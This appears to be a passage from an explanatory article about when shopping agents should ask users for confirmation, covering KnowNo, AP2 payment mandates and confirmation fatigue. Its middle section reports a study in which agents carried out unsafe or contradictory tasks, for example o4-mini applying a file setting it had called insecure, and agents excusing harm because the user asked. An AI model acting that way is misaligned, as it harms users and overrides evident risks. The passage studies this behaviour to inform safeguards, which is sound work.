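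If the new situation comes from the same distribution as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The right option passes the threshold if that score falls within the first 18 places, which has a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities usually leave more options, so the agent asks more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step at which the model was least confident in the right option. They report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

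If all the examples are orders at ordinary prices, this guarantee no longer applies once the price has doubled, and neither does the learning bound for SMARTedit. An agent that tends to copy its last purchase might assign the usual brand a probability of 0.9 at $31, and with KnowNo it would buy that brand without asking.

Adding some price jumps to the examples doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee is an average over all situations. If 5% of orders involve a price jump, an agent could get all of them wrong and still meet a 90% target. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly when asked. When the model's options miss what the person intends, option E lets the person supply the missing step, but only if the model gives E enough probability to pass the threshold.

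### Agents that carry on regardless

A method for deciding when to ask is of little use if the agent never considers whether to act. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for OSWorld's virtual desktop, 30 of each of three kinds, and ran nine models for up to 15 steps per task. Another model judged whether each agent had intended to pursue the goal blindly and whether it had fully carried out the undesired action:

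| Kind of task | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless until the agent looks at the context | Post the text of a file as a comment, when the file contains a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous | Run "a script" that tidies a folder, when there are two and the wrong choice deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

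Across all tasks, the agents intended the undesired action 80.8% of the time and carried it out 41.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4 intended it least often (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (95.5%). Two small models intended it in more than 84% of tasks but carried it out in only about a fifth, because they were less capable rather than more careful.

The ambiguous tasks most resemble replay, because the agent has to fill a gap in what the user said. Shayegani and colleagues also describe agents that considered where to click but not whether to click, and others that recognized a danger and went ahead anyway. For example, o4-mini wrote that a file setting was insecure, named a safer one and then applied the insecure one. Other agents justified a harmful step by pointing out that the user had asked for it. A recording could make that excuse more persuasive, because the user has performed the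 steps as well as asked for them.

Instructions to be careful helped some models a lot. A prompt telling the agent to pause before each step and reflect on the context and its past actions reduced the rate of blind intentions from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Other models improved less, and one small model became slightly worse. A similar instruction is probably worth including in a skill, but an agent with a card number needs a stronger safeguard.

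The 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in everyday work. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably brought out the behaviour, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Every task also contained a reason for caution, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score, and the results don't measure how many needless questions the careful prompt would cause on ordinary tasks.

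### Limits the user sets in advance

A user can make some decisions before the agent starts, such as the maximum price, and have software outside the agent enforce them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open specification for doing this with purchases. On April 28, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, announced that it would develop standards for agents that buy things, drawing on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

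AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed permissions. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the company that supplies the card details verifies it. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and its price. If they will be absent, they sign an *open* mandate that contains only conditions, and the agent later signs a *closed* one for a particular basket. Ordinary program code, not a language model, must check that the basket meets the conditions. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the design should constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy".

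The available conditions are listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. Applied to the coffee order, they could look like this:

| Condition | Setting for the coffee order | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable items | the usual brand's product number | the sponsored coffee |
| Allowed merchants | the usual shop | an unfamiliar seller |
| Amount per payment | at most $20 | the $31 bag |
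| Recurrence | monthly, at most 12 times | a second order in the same week |
| Total budget | $200 | a year of orders at close to $20 each |
| Expiry | in three months | orders that go on after everyone has forgotten them |

These limits restrict the loss directly and don't depend on an estimate of *p*, so they still help when the true intent isn't among the agent's hypotheses. The office with the capsule machine would still receive beans, but for no more than three months. After the expiry date, the agent must ask the user for a new permission, which is a natural time to check whether anyone still wants beans.

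AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that if a basket doesn't meet the conditions, the merchant or card provider can return an "unresolved_constraint" error and bring the user back to approve the final basket, rather than letting the purchase fail silently. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require confirmation.

A mandate can't correct a misunderstanding that existed when the user signed it. The agent works out what the user wants before drafting the conditions, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should do so. An agent that wrongly concluded from the recording that the user buys the cheapest coffee could list a dozen brands as acceptable. For purchases made in the user's absence, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy, and the user must approve this and confirm their identity. This gives the user a chance to catch the error if they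 read the list.

AP2 version 0.2 also suits single purchases better than recurring ones. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent complete its task, and the sample mandates last one hour. It allows a payment mandate to recur monthly, up to 12 times in its example. But the main specification forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the agent has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several baskets with the same permission. It isn't clear how a monthly order could satisfy both rules.

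Even a price ceiling can fail if two programs interpret it in different units. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is "100.50", which looks like dollars. If one program wrote a $20 limit as 2000 and another read that number as dollars, the agent could spend up to $2,000.

### Questions that nobody reads

An agent that asks about everything saves the user little work, and a user who sees the same request every month may start approving it without reading. There is some evidence for these concerns from older systems. SmallStar's early questions distracted users, and some people accepted Eager's offer without checking its predictions. These were small studies of other kinds of software, so they can't show how often people would approve an agent's purchase without reading the request.

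The decision rule can take this into account. If the user reads the question with probability ρ and otherwise approves whatever the agent proposes, asking is better than acting only when

ρ × *p* × *L* > *c*

For the $31 coffee, a question is worth asking if the chance that the user reads it is above about 8%. But the number of questions can affect that chance. Suppose the price jumps once a year and the other eleven orders are fine. With invented reading rates, the year might look like this:

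| Policy | Questions a year | Chance that the user reads the important one | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | – | $12.50 |
| Ask every month | 12 | 5% | $23.90 |
| Ask only after a large price change | 1 | 80% | $3.50 |

In this example, asking every month is worse than never asking, even if approving without reading costs only 10 cents, which would bring the total to about $13.60. The objection is therefore strong against routine confirmation of every order, but not against a rare question asked for a specific reason.

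It is hard to judge whether an agent should ask for confirmation before every irreversible step, because the possible loss varies. A bank transfer to a new account risks enough money to justify asking, even if users often don't read the question. If the agent is buying a $14 bag of coffee that the shop will take back, a signed price ceiling and a short expiry provide most of the same protection without interrupting the user.

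The agent's question should state what has changed and offer specific choices instead of a "yes" button, because a user can approve "Place the usual order?" out of habit. For example, it could ask, "The usual coffee costs $31, up from $14. Should I buy it, buy another brand for $12, or skip this month?" It should also offer "something else", so that a user can mention, for example, that they have a capsule machine. The agent can save the answer in the skill and ask less often in future. Choosing to skip shows that $31 is too much but not whether $22 would be, so the agent should ask for a price limit in the same message.
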